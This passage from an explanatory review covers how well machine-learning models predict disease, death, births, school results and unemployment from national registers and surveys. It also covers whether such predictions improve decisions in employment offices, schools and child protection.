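The researchers also generated complete lives from birth, starting with only a randomly assigned sex, and trained a new copy of Delphi on these invented people alone. It scored 0.74 on real volunteers, against 0.76 for the original. The synthetic lives therefore preserve most of the patterns the original model had found, but they can't contain any it had missed. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* (2026) applies the same idea to records from Andalusia's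 public health database, with chronic kidney disease as the outcome. Accurate predictions don't show whether synthetic data protect the people in the original records. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi's generated lives were no more similar to the training records than other real people's lives were.

### When a model crosses a border

A model trained on one country's records may depend on how that country's doctors and clerks work. Shmatko and colleagues tested this by running Delphi, without retraining it, on register data from 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. Danish rules required the data to stay in Denmark, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry portal, so the researchers analysed it there through secure systems.

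In this test, the model used records up to a cut-off date to predict diagnoses made one to two years later. Its average score was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 on the equivalent British test. The drop is small, given that the Danish registers have no data on smoking, drinking or weight and that the team had to convert pre-1995 diagnoses from an older coding system. Most diseases that were easy to predict in Britain were also easy to predict in Denmark.

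In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning–Based Model of Mortality Risk*, Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues (2024) used Swedish registers to predict death within two years of a first episode of psychosis. They trained the model on 20,000 patients and reduced its inputs to five: age, sex, substance use disorders, earlier hospital stays for physical illness, and the length of the first hospital stay for psychosis. They tested it on other Swedish patients and 1,490 Finnish patients.

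In *Machine learning-based mortality risk assessment in first-episode bipolar disorder* (2025), Lieslehto, Tiihonen and colleagues applied the same model, again without retraining, to patients with a different diagnosis.

| Model and outcome | AUC, home country | AUC, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M, new diagnoses | 0.69 (UK) | 0.67 (Denmark) |
| Psychosis, death within 2 years | 0.70 (Sweden) | 0.67 (Finland) |
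| Bipolar disorder, death within 2 years | 0.77 (Sweden) | 0.71 (Finland) |
| Bipolar disorder, death within 10 years | 0.71 (Sweden) | 0.71 (Finland) |

Only 31 of the Finnish psychosis patients died within two years, so the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.56 to 0.78. The bipolar study had 166 Finnish and 178 Swedish deaths, so its fall from 0.77 to 0.71 is more credible, although the margins of error still overlap. That fall had disappeared by ten years.

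These figures come from quite different groups of patients. The Finnish psychosis group were all hospital inpatients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, who entered the data from 1998 onwards. Nearly two thirds of the Swedes were diagnosed as outpatients, from 2006 onwards, and many had less severe or briefer conditions.

This changes the meaning of one of the five facts, the length of the initial hospital stay. In the Swedish training data, patients who died had stayed longer than survivors (a median of five days against two). In Finland, those who died had stayed for less time than survivors (38 days against 45), though there were so few deaths that the difference could be chance. The model treats a long stay as a sign of higher risk in both countries, although stays of several weeks were normal in Finland.

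Lieslehto and colleagues also report good calibration, meaning that predicted risks match observed death rates. One of their measures, the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome), was 0.02 in both countries. About 2% of patients died, so a model that gave everyone a 2% risk would score about the same, which makes this score weak evidence for the model. The sensitivity and false alarm rate are more informative. In Finland, the model flagged about 20 of the 31 patients who died and some 400 who did not, so around one flag in 21 was correct.

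Moving a model between continents also means dealing with differences in coding. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model trained on German-coded records and tested on two collections of American patients. The researchers first had to match the German diagnosis codes to the American ones. Without retraining, the model reached AUCs of 0.694 and 0.668 for kidney disease, but its accuracy fell for heart disease and infections. It probably helps that blood tests reveal failing kidneys in much the same way everywhere.

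### More kinds of record

These models use more kinds of record, more people and more complex software than a simple table of ages. The Finnish study offers the most detailed evidence on how much the different kinds of record contribute. It used Shapley values, which estimate how much each record shifts a prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other records. Operations and diagnoses from hospitals and specialists mattered most, followed by primary care, and socioeconomic records mattered least. Among records that at least one person in 1,000 had, the 100 most influential included 48 specialist diagnoses, 39 surgical procedures, nine medicine purchases, four primary care records and no socioeconomic records.

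Vabalas and colleagues expected money and work to matter more in the long run, but the ranking hardly changed when they repeated the calculation without the last five years of records.

Poverty could still have a large effect on when people die. If it makes someone ill, the hospital records the illness, and the diagnosis then accounts for the added risk in the model. Other records can also partly replace health records, since the Danish model life2vec kept about three quarters of its score without any health data. Its subjects were of working age, when illness often leads to lost pay, whereas most of the Finns who died were pensioners.

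Adding more variables to a few well-chosen ones can improve predictions very little. Lieslehto and colleagues got an AUC of 0.71 using 51 variables on psychosis patients, including education, employment and medication, and 0.70 using five. In the bipolar study, a new model with 57 variables scored 0.78 and the old five-variable model scored 0.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Genetic data slightly improve disease predictions based on education records. *Association and risk prediction of 19 complex diseases with polygenic scores* (Hagenbeek, Richmond and colleagues, 2026) studied 743,194 adults in Finland and the United Kingdom, combining their education with polygenic scores, which sum the small effects of many genetic variants. Each improved prediction on its own, and using both gave a further modest gain for 16 of the 19 diseases in the Finnish data and 12 in UK Biobank.

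### More people

Shmatko and colleagues trained versions of Delphi on groups of different sizes, and larger groups gave better predictions. Søren Brunak, one of the team, calls the model a prototype in a University of Copenhagen news release (2025). According to the release, predicting several diseases ahead will require data on more people than the roughly 400,000 used so far.

A national register of any size also covers the people a volunteer study misses. UK Biobank's participants are richer, better educated and more often white than the British public. They had to survive until they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no earlier deaths and too few cases of the deadliest diseases. The data also include little information on anyone over 80.

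Registers can still mislead a model when one part of the health system supplies more records than another. In UK Biobank, which links such sources for only some participants, Delphi predicted diseases found only in hospital records at a rate ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record than for people without one. Some of this gap is real, because hospital patients are sicker, but some of it only reflects whose hospital files the researchers had.

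Research on larger collections is under way, including Foresight, a model trained on English NHS records from far more people than Delphi used. A 2026 paper on a Japanese model has "nationwide" in its title, but the model used data from about 2.3 million patients at 32 of the 519 hospitals in a commercial database of insurance claims.

### A bigger model

The Japanese work is most informative about model size. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, trained five transformers, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, to fill in missing diagnoses and medicines. They then fine-tuned each to predict two diseases and two new prescriptions within a year.

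Models with 32 million or more parameters were better than smaller ones at predicting high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Predictions of the prescriptions stopped improving at 11 million, and the 11-million model took 54 hours to pre-train instead of 232. Aratake and colleagues suggest that a new prescription depends mostly on recent events and treatment guidelines, while a disease develops over a longer history. Delphi worked best at about 2 million parameters, and making it larger without adding more people did not help.

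The best Japanese transformer beat boosted trees on all four tasks, by a measure based on precision and recall. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from one Boston hospital, where a generative transformer predicted deaths and intensive care admissions better than a simpler model.

These gains look larger than the one in Finland, where boosted trees came within 0.006 of the neural network's AUC. The amount of labelled data may explain the larger gain in Japan. Aratake and colleagues gave every model only 100 to 1,000 patients with known outcomes, to imitate a clinic with few cases. The transformers, unlike the trees, had already trained on the records of 1.6 million other patients. In Finland, the trees could learn from the recorded outcomes of more than three million people.

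## How well do registers predict births, school results and other turns in a life?

Fatal illness usually shows up in medical records before death, but official files hold fewer early signs of poor school results or a first child. The best-known attempt to predict such outcomes, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a survey instead of registers. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports its results.

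The survey follows children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. In 2017 the organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They asked for predictions of six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as going hungry, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The teams received the outcomes for half of the families to train on, and the organisers scored them on families from the other half. The score was R²:

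R² = 1 − (squared error of the model ÷ squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

A model no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The 160 teams used many different methods, and none predicted well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert was only somewhat worse. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the large errors fell on the same families whatever the method.

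*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* cautions about comparing these scores across outcomes. In the training data, 23% of carers had taken job training, 21% had lost a job and 6% of families had faced eviction. Predicting the average for every case gives a squared error of about 0.18 for job training and 0.06 for eviction, so the same R² means a larger reduction in error for job training than for eviction.

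### Hundreds of outcomes from the same survey

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and its organisers might have picked unusually difficult ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes. Neither it nor the Challenge used registers.

Researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on half of the families and kept the other half for a final check after peer review. They picked the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a model that did well by chance could not inflate the result. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average.

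Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a regression on a single variable that a program picked. The median gain from the extra modelling was 0.01.

| Outcome at age 15 | R², best model | R², one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Number of schools attended | 0.27 | 0.22 |
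| Ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Grade average | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Ever taken honours courses | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical traits, which change slowly or in a regular way. For height, the best model did much better than one that used only the child's sex, but adding height at age nine to the simpler model raised its score to 0.62, matching the best model.

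School results were harder to predict. The 0.17 for grades is close to the Challenge winner's 0.19, which suggests the automated method was about as good as the teams' hand-built ones. The teenagers in this survey reported their own grades, so some of the error may come from bad memory or boasting. Outcomes that combined several answers had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for the rest, probably because random errors in single answers partly cancel out when combined.

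Cantrell and colleagues left out two questions, on whether the teenager had ever liked a girl or a boy as more than a friend. They judged that models predicting the answers could do harm, and they foresaw no benefit.

Registers might predict better than the survey models because they cover far more people, or worse because officials choose what to record for their own purposes. The survey models predicted six years ahead, while social services often want to know about the next few weeks or months.

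### Why similar children got different grades

To find out why grades were so hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the survey. They chose many whose child had done much better or much worse than the Challenge's best model predicted. They also split a model's error into two parts:

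expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

If a thousand children have identical records up to age nine, their grades at 15 will still differ. The spread of those grades around the group's average is the irreducible error. No algorithm can remove this error, because it has to give all thousand children the same prediction. Learning error is the gap between that prediction and the group's true average, and a better method or more data can narrow that gap.

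Adding families reduces only the learning error, while adding variables reduces the irreducible error by separating children who used to look the same. But more variables can make learning harder. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so almost no child would have an exact match to learn from.

The interviews gave examples of what the variables missed. A boy the researchers call Charles reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. He attended school online, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. Bella's grades fell after her father died and her mother became depressed, both after the last data the model could use. Lola averaged 3.75 against a predicted 3.04, helped by an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school and grandparents who lent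 their address so that she could attend a better school. At age nine, Hennessey had told the interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, but the two fought physically. She averaged 1.25 against a predicted 2.71.

A population register could have linked Lola to her grandparents. It would also have recorded the death of Bella's father, too late for a prediction made when she was nine but in time for an agency that updated its predictions every year. No official file would have shown that Charles was in the basement.

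### A contest to predict births

The PreFer contest (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) tested registers and a survey on the same task. Researchers had to use data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child in the next three years. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues published the results in *Births are difficult to predict* (September 2026).

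The registers covered about 5.9 million people. They held data on families, addresses, income, wealth, jobs, education and benefits, some of it from the mid-1990s, and listed each person's relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out prescriptions, treatments and health costs because they were sensitive. The teams trained their models on data from 70% of the people, about 4 million.

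The survey was the LISS panel, which has questioned a representative sample of Dutch households since 2007 on subjects such as money and personality. It had 6,877 members in the right age group, but most had dropped out by 2023, and the researchers knew the outcome for only 1,382. They used 987 of these for training and 395 for testing.

In the survey part, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models. Twelve teams went on to use the registers and submitted 11 models. The same team won both parts, using boosted trees. Its register model used about 100 hand-picked variables and kept the software's default settings.

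| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, a few basic facts only | 49% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Registers, best model | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 76% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Survey, best model | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The basic facts were age, sex, education, partnership and children. Of 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child in the three years. The best register model flagged about 175 people, including 96 of those who had a child, and missed the other 54.

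The winning model's F1 score was three times that of the basic model, but this overstates the improvement. The basic model flagged only people whose estimated chance was above 50%, which few people reach, while the winning team lowered its threshold to get the best F1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It rose from 0.79 to 0.89, which means the winning model ranked about half as many pairs of people wrongly.

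### The transformer and the language model

Two entries used the order of events in each life. For one, a team pre-trained a transformer much like life2vec, with 8 million parameters, on about 19 million life sequences. For the other, a team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on "books of life", which are registers rewritten as short biographies. Both entries scored 0.57.

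The team reports that most of the language model's score came from a boosted-tree model's predictions. It limited each biography to about 1,000 tokens and added a phrase giving the probability of a birth that the boosted-tree model had calculated. In the team's own tests, the biographies did worse without this phrase. In another entry, two teams instead inserted the contest winner's probabilities into the biographies. That entry scored 0.50, well below the 0.59 that the winning model had reached by itself.

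Liu and colleagues, who built the German life-course model, suggest that conventional methods may have predicted lives poorly because they discard the order of events. The Dutch results on births give that idea little support, since boosted trees using tabular data did slightly better than a transformer trained on sequences. But the test was limited because both sequence models were small, the secure system restricted their computing time, and the contest ran in 2024, when language models were much weaker than today's.

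### Putting the two scores on one scale

Birth predictions scored an F1 of 0.76 using a survey of 1,382 people and 0.59 using registers covering 5.9 million. Part of the gap comes from the higher share of new parents in the survey's test group, 22% against 15% in the register population, which alone raises the survey's F1. New parents were over-represented because the researchers knew the outcome for a panel member who reported a new baby in 2021 and then stopped answering, but not for one who reported no baby that year and then stopped, since a child might have arrived later.

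Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this in two steps:

| | Survey F1 | Register F1 |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Survey model retrained on people with a 15% base rate | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Test group also reduced to a 15% base rate | 0.63 | 0.59 |

They first filled in missing outcomes from the registers, which gave them 1,688 people to train on. They then removed new parents at random from the test group, repeating this 1,000 times to average out the effect of chance. The plausible range for the final survey score is 0.56 to 0.69, which includes the register score.

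Both models also made predictions for the same people, the survey's test group. The register model's mean squared error was 0.12 and the survey model's was 0.09, a difference that chance would not easily explain. The survey model had a small advantage because it had trained on members of the same panel. Even so, a model trained on fewer than 1,700 survey respondents matched, and probably beat, one trained on 4 million register entries.

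The way household records are compiled made the registers look better at predicting births than they were. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, works out which unmarried people live together partly from whether they later have a child together, so a few of the 2020 household records reflected births in early 2021. This could have affected 4% of the births in the test group. Leaving out those people lowered the winning entry's score only from 0.59 to 0.58, but another entry's fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

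### More people or more facts

To see whether more data would help, Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on random groups of different sizes. With a group as small as the survey's, it scored 0.50. The score rose as they added people, but only slightly beyond about 100,000. The smaller register of a country of a few million people would therefore be almost as useful as the Dutch one, at least for this kind of model. They did not repeat the test with the transformer, which might gain more from extra people.

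The survey model's curve also flattened, after about 1,000 people. This is weaker evidence because the curve stops at 1,688 people, so we can't tell from it what 50,000 respondents would add.

Much of the survey's strength came from asking people what they planned. It asked whether they expected more children and within how many years, and it recorded whether they or their partner were already pregnant. A model using only these answers scored 0.64, better than 62% of the submitted survey models. Removing the intentions from the winning model lowered its score from 0.76 to 0.65. A second model could use any of the remaining variables as a substitute, but its score still fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

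The 0.65 for the survey model without the questions about plans is not adjusted for the base rate. If adjustment lowered it as much as it lowered the full model's score, it would be about 0.52, below the registers' 0.59. By that rough estimate, the survey's lead depended entirely on those questions.

Registers still improved the survey model's predictions. Its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when the researchers added the register model's predicted probabilities as an extra variable. (This 0.63 comes from a separately retrained model and matches the adjusted score by coincidence.) Further experiments traced the gain to the larger number of people in the registers and to their additional variables. A register model limited to variables that the survey also had raised the score to 0.65, but only when it was trained on all 4 million people. Using all the register variables raised it to 0.68. The test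 group included only about 88 new parents, so a rise of 0.05 means identifying about half a dozen more of them, and the split between the two sources is uncertain.

### A ceiling set by biology

Even a model with perfect information about a couple's plans could not know the month in which they will conceive. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much this kind of chance limits prediction by simulating births in an artificial population:

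1. They drew people at random, with repeats, from 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each one's age, partnership status and intention to have a child within three years.
2. They gave each simulated person a monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age, and an age at which she becomes sterile. Both came from published research on fertility.
3. Everyone with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive every month. A random draw decided whether she succeeded, and another decided whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth.
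4. Everyone else had no child, except for some women with partners whom the program picked at random to have a birth through contraceptive failure.
5. They trained a simple model on part of this population, using only age, partnership and intention, and tested it on the rest.

Nothing else affects births in the simulation, so any error the model makes is due to chance. Its F1 score is then the ceiling.

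The result depends mostly on the fourth step. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those follow from using no contraception or using it badly, which a model might partly predict. The researchers therefore varied the share of births due to contraceptive failure from 1% to 17%. At 1%, there are about 10 unpredictable births for every 1,000 planned ones, and at 17% there are about 205.

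| Share of births from contraceptive failure | Ceiling, registers | Ceiling, survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 17% | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Chance in conception would limit the accuracy of birth predictions much less over three years than over six months. A couple with a 20% chance of conceiving each month would almost certainly conceive early enough for a birth within three years, while a couple with a 5% chance would fail to do so about a quarter of the time.

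### Is the rest missing information?

The best register model scored 0.59, and the ceiling is between 0.88 and 0.96. This gap does not necessarily mean that the registers lack information a government could add by linking more files.

The survey shows that people's plans help predict births, and the combined model shows that the survey and the registers each contain information the other lacks. The survey could identify some existing pregnancies, but the contest's registers could not because they had no medical data. Babies born in the first nine months of 2021 had mostly been conceived by the end of 2020, and they make up about a quarter of the births in the three years. Sivak and colleagues also mention genetic data as a possible addition, though they expect modest gains.

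Learning error probably accounts for little of the models' error. The learning curve is nearly flat, very different methods gave similar scores, and combining the models did not help. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

The weak point in the argument is the ceiling, because the simulation assumes that people never change their minds, couples never separate, both partners agree, and anyone who wants a child starts trying at once. Under these assumptions, a model needed only age, partnership and intention to score 0.94 on the survey population. Real respondents had also stated their intentions, but a model using only those answers scored 0.64. Adding the rest of the survey, with thousands of variables to choose from, raised this only to 0.76. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from what people did after answering the questions, or from vague answers.

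Some couples are visibly likelier to separate than others, but records from 2020 cannot include a break-up in 2022, just as earlier data could not include the death of Bella's father. The register model's recall was highest for births in early 2021 and fell for later ones. A build-up of such events over time could explain this, but so could pregnancies already under way in 2020.

Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that their ceiling is probably too high, because chance also affects jobs, health and relationships. But some of what they treat as chance, such as how easily a woman conceives, may be partly predictable from genes or medical history. The true limit for a three-year prediction is probably well below 0.88, but it cannot be determined from the contest.

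### Does this contradict life2vec?

In the preprint on life2vec, the Danish model of life events, Germans Savcisens and colleagues contrasted their work with the Fragile Families Challenge and wrote that with highly detailed data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". The Dutch team, whose many co-authors include Savcisens, called its own predictions only moderately accurate.

The results of life2vec and the Dutch birth models differ much less than the descriptions of them. Life2vec predicted deaths with a balanced accuracy of 78.8%, a measure that does not depend on the base rate. The best Dutch register model identified 64% of new parents and 91% of everyone else, which gives a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. It had higher F1 and MCC scores than life2vec (0.59 and 0.52, against 0.44 and 0.41), partly because births are more common than deaths at these ages. Described the way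 the press described life2vec, the Dutch model predicts births with 78% accuracy.

The two studies disagree more about why predictions succeed. Savcisens and colleagues credited the detail of the Danish registers for predictions that the Challenge had put in doubt. The Dutch register model's R² of 0.35 is higher than any score in the Challenge, but the outcomes, countries and forecast lengths all differ, and a model using the small Dutch survey scored 0.53. Cantrell and colleagues also found outcomes in the American survey that were much more predictable than the Challenge's six. The choice of outcome can therefore matter more than the amount of detail.

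The preprint also claimed that the transformer far outperformed existing methods, but did not compare it with boosted trees. Several teams used boosted trees in the Dutch contest, where a similar transformer came 0.02 behind.

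## Do better predictions lead to better decisions?

Accurate predictions do not improve outcomes by themselves. Suppose a school counsellor receives a model's list of 20 pupils who are likely to leave without a diploma. The list helps only if the counsellor has time to see them, if tutoring or counselling keeps some of them in school, and if their teachers had not already noticed that they were at risk. AUC and F1 measure none of these things. To learn whether a model is worth having, an agency needs to compare the results its staff achieve with and without it.

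### A better model or more appointments

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked whether an agency with some money to spend should buy a more accurate model or help more people. In the set-up, the agency can help only a share α of the population, and it chooses the people whom the model expects to gain most. Perdomo compares the two options using the prediction-access ratio, or PAR:

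PAR = added benefit from helping slightly more people ÷ added benefit from predicting slightly better

If people's gains follow a bell curve, the ratio is r ÷ α, where r is the correlation between predicted and real gains and α is the share of people the programme has places for. For a programme with places for 5% of people and a model with an r of 0.2, which explains 4% of the variation in gains, the ratio is 4. Adding a percentage point of capacity would then do roughly four times as much good as raising r by 0.01.

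Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio to agencies that want to find the people in most need, whether or not those people would gain most. Here β is the share of the population that the agency wants to find, and α is the share that it can see. The value V of the system is the share of the neediest people whom the agency sees, which is the model's recall. With bell-curve outcomes and errors,

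V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) ÷ β

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve quantities with correlation ρ both fall below their cut-offs, and ρ is the square root of the model's R².

Imagine an employment office with 1,000 new jobseekers, of whom 150 will still be out of work in a year. It has time to interview 100 of them, and its model has an R² of 0.15. The formula gives these results:

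| Model's R² | Interviews | Future long-term unemployed found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 43 |
| 0.15 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 60 |

Raising the R² by 0.1 finds eight more people, while raising capacity by ten percentage points finds 25 more, so the PAR is about 3. The office should therefore pay for more interviews unless they cost over three times as much as the better model. To match the gain from 100 extra interviews by prediction alone, it would need an R² of about 0.5. The best Dutch register model of births reached 0.35.

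Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues find that a small improvement in prediction matters most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the office has the capacity to see about as many people as it wants to find. When R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and capacity is no larger than the target group, adding one percentage point of capacity is worth at least as much as raising R² by 0.01.

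An office can compare hiring interviewers with improving its predictions only if it knows what each would cost. It can look up an interviewer's salary, but it may not know the cost of raising R² by another 0.1, and adding more people's records may hardly raise it, as with the Dutch birth predictions.

The mathematics also assumes that the agency is providing a benefit. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count a false alarm as harmless, which is reasonable for an interview with a job adviser. A fraud investigation or a visit from child protection can hurt a family that did nothing wrong, and Perdomo excludes such cases from the results.

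### Finding the long-term unemployed in Germany

To check the theory on real records, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used German administrative data on jobs, benefits and training. The data covered 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, among 274,515 people. They trained boosted trees on spells from the first two years to predict how long a new jobseeker would stay unemployed. On spells that began in 2015, the model had an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted over a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment.

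An office that interviewed the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells of unemployment would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that interviewed the top 25% would reach 56%. With 1,000 jobseekers, that means 42 people from 100 interviews and 84 from 250. Of the 150 additional interviews, 28% would reach someone who is long-term unemployed, nearly double the rate among all jobseekers. To reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to interview about 40% of all jobseekers.

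The researchers then replaced the boosted trees with a single decision tree, four questions deep. Its R² was 5% lower, and it identified 1% to 8% fewer of the target group, depending on capacity. A caseworker could explain this tree to a jobseeker, and an office could make up the difference with a few more interviews.

The German study does not show that interviews shorten unemployment. Whether they do depends on what the office can offer, and some offers work. *What Works for the Unemployed?* used the fact that Danish jobseekers are assigned to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers send more people on courses than others. Among people whose place on a course depended on which caseworker they got, classroom training raised employment by 29% two years after the job loss. But the people at highest risk of long unemployment are not necessarily those who gain most from a course,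 so a risk score alone is not enough to decide whom to send.

### A warning to Danish jobseekers

From July 2015 to August 2017, Denmark's employment agency ran a risk model on new claimants. About 40% of them answered a voluntary online survey. The agency fed their answers and administrative records into a decision tree that predicted who would be unemployed for at least 26 weeks. People classed as high risk saw an on-screen message that similar people had found it harder to get a new job. Their caseworkers also received the classification.

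For many people, the classification depended on whether they had passed a particular birthday (28, 29, 54 or 56). *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling* (Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen, 2024) uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing people just above and just below these ages. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the birthday should be the effect of the classification.

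The people just over the line were 6.8 percentage points less likely to be on unemployment benefits after 26 weeks, a fall of 16%. That looks like a success until one asks where they went:

| Change after 26 weeks, in percentage points | Young men | Young women | Older men | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On unemployment benefits | −29.7* | −4.6 | −1.9 | −8.9* |
| In paid work | +14.2 | −9.4 | −5.5 | +5.3 |
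| On parental leave | +0.6 | +5.9* | 0 | 0 |
| On sickness benefits | 0 | +0.9 | +3.5 | +2.1 |
| No benefits and no job | +8.1 | +9.5* | +4.5 | +1.5 |

The asterisks mark changes that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the message led young men and older women to search harder, and discouraged young women and older men. The evidence for discouragement is somewhat stronger, since none of the changes in paid work has an asterisk. The young groups are also small (454 men and 823 women), so the size of the effect on young men is very uncertain.

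Caseworkers seem to have ignored the classification. Most told the agency that it did not influence their advice, and the records show no change in how often they met high-risk jobseekers or sent them on programmes. The model's effect came from people being told that their prospects were poor. The agency revised the model in 2017 and abolished the risk assessment in March 2022.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

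The longest-running test of this question comes from schools. By 2015, just over half of the American public schools in a federal survey had an early warning system for dropout. Wisconsin ran one, called DEWS, from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil and school, including test scores, attendance, family income and school size.

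*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils (aged 13 to 14) against whether they later graduated on time. The AUC was 0.80. Almost 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of the high-risk group, which made up 11% of pupils.

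The scores understated everyone's chances of graduating, but by more for White pupils. Of White pupils with scores around 0.35, 80% graduated, the same rate as for other pupils with scores nearer 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached White pupils before equally needy pupils from other groups.

Perdomo and colleagues studied the effect on graduation by comparing pupils whose scores fell just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. They estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the margin of error runs from −2 to +12 points, so the label may have had no effect. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the line, in the roughly two thirds of districts that logged in at least once a year.

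How schools used the scores may explain the weak result. The state advised them to look at high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave no detailed instructions on what to do for these pupils and kept no systematic record of what schools did. An earlier randomised trial of a similar system, in 73 Midwestern schools, found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in suspensions or low grades.

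### School information instead of personal files

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the variables and another on only those describing schools and districts, such as spending per pupil, school size and local income. They used each model to choose the 11% of pupils most in need from 40,000 pupils kept out of training.

| The 11% of pupils chosen | All information | School and district only |
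|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

Perdomo and colleagues argue that both lists are equally useful. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for any pupil not already near 100%, then tutoring 1,000 pupils from either list produces 50 more graduates. School-level targeting needs no personal files, and it lets a state spend on things pupils share, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

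The argument depends on tutoring working equally well for everyone. If tutoring instead kept one in ten would-be dropouts in school until they graduated, the full model's list would produce 39 additional graduates per 1,000 pupils, compared with 32 for the school list. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. Nobody recorded what Wisconsin's schools did for high-risk pupils, so it's impossible to tell from the data which assumption is closer to the truth.

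### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that a score can improve decisions comes from a large county in Colorado. Its child protection agency receives more reports of suspected abuse and neglect than it can investigate, so teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to visit. They choose about 30% of reports.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a tool that summarises a family's past contact with the agency in a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the state will remove the child from home within two years. Its developers trained the tool on about 500,000 past reports, and its AUC was 0.76. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly decided whether the team could see the scores for each household. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could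 see one.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, at about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

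These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Chance alone would produce a fall this large in the index about 5% of the time, and in injuries about 7% of the time. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though chance alone would produce the weakest of these about 10% of the time.

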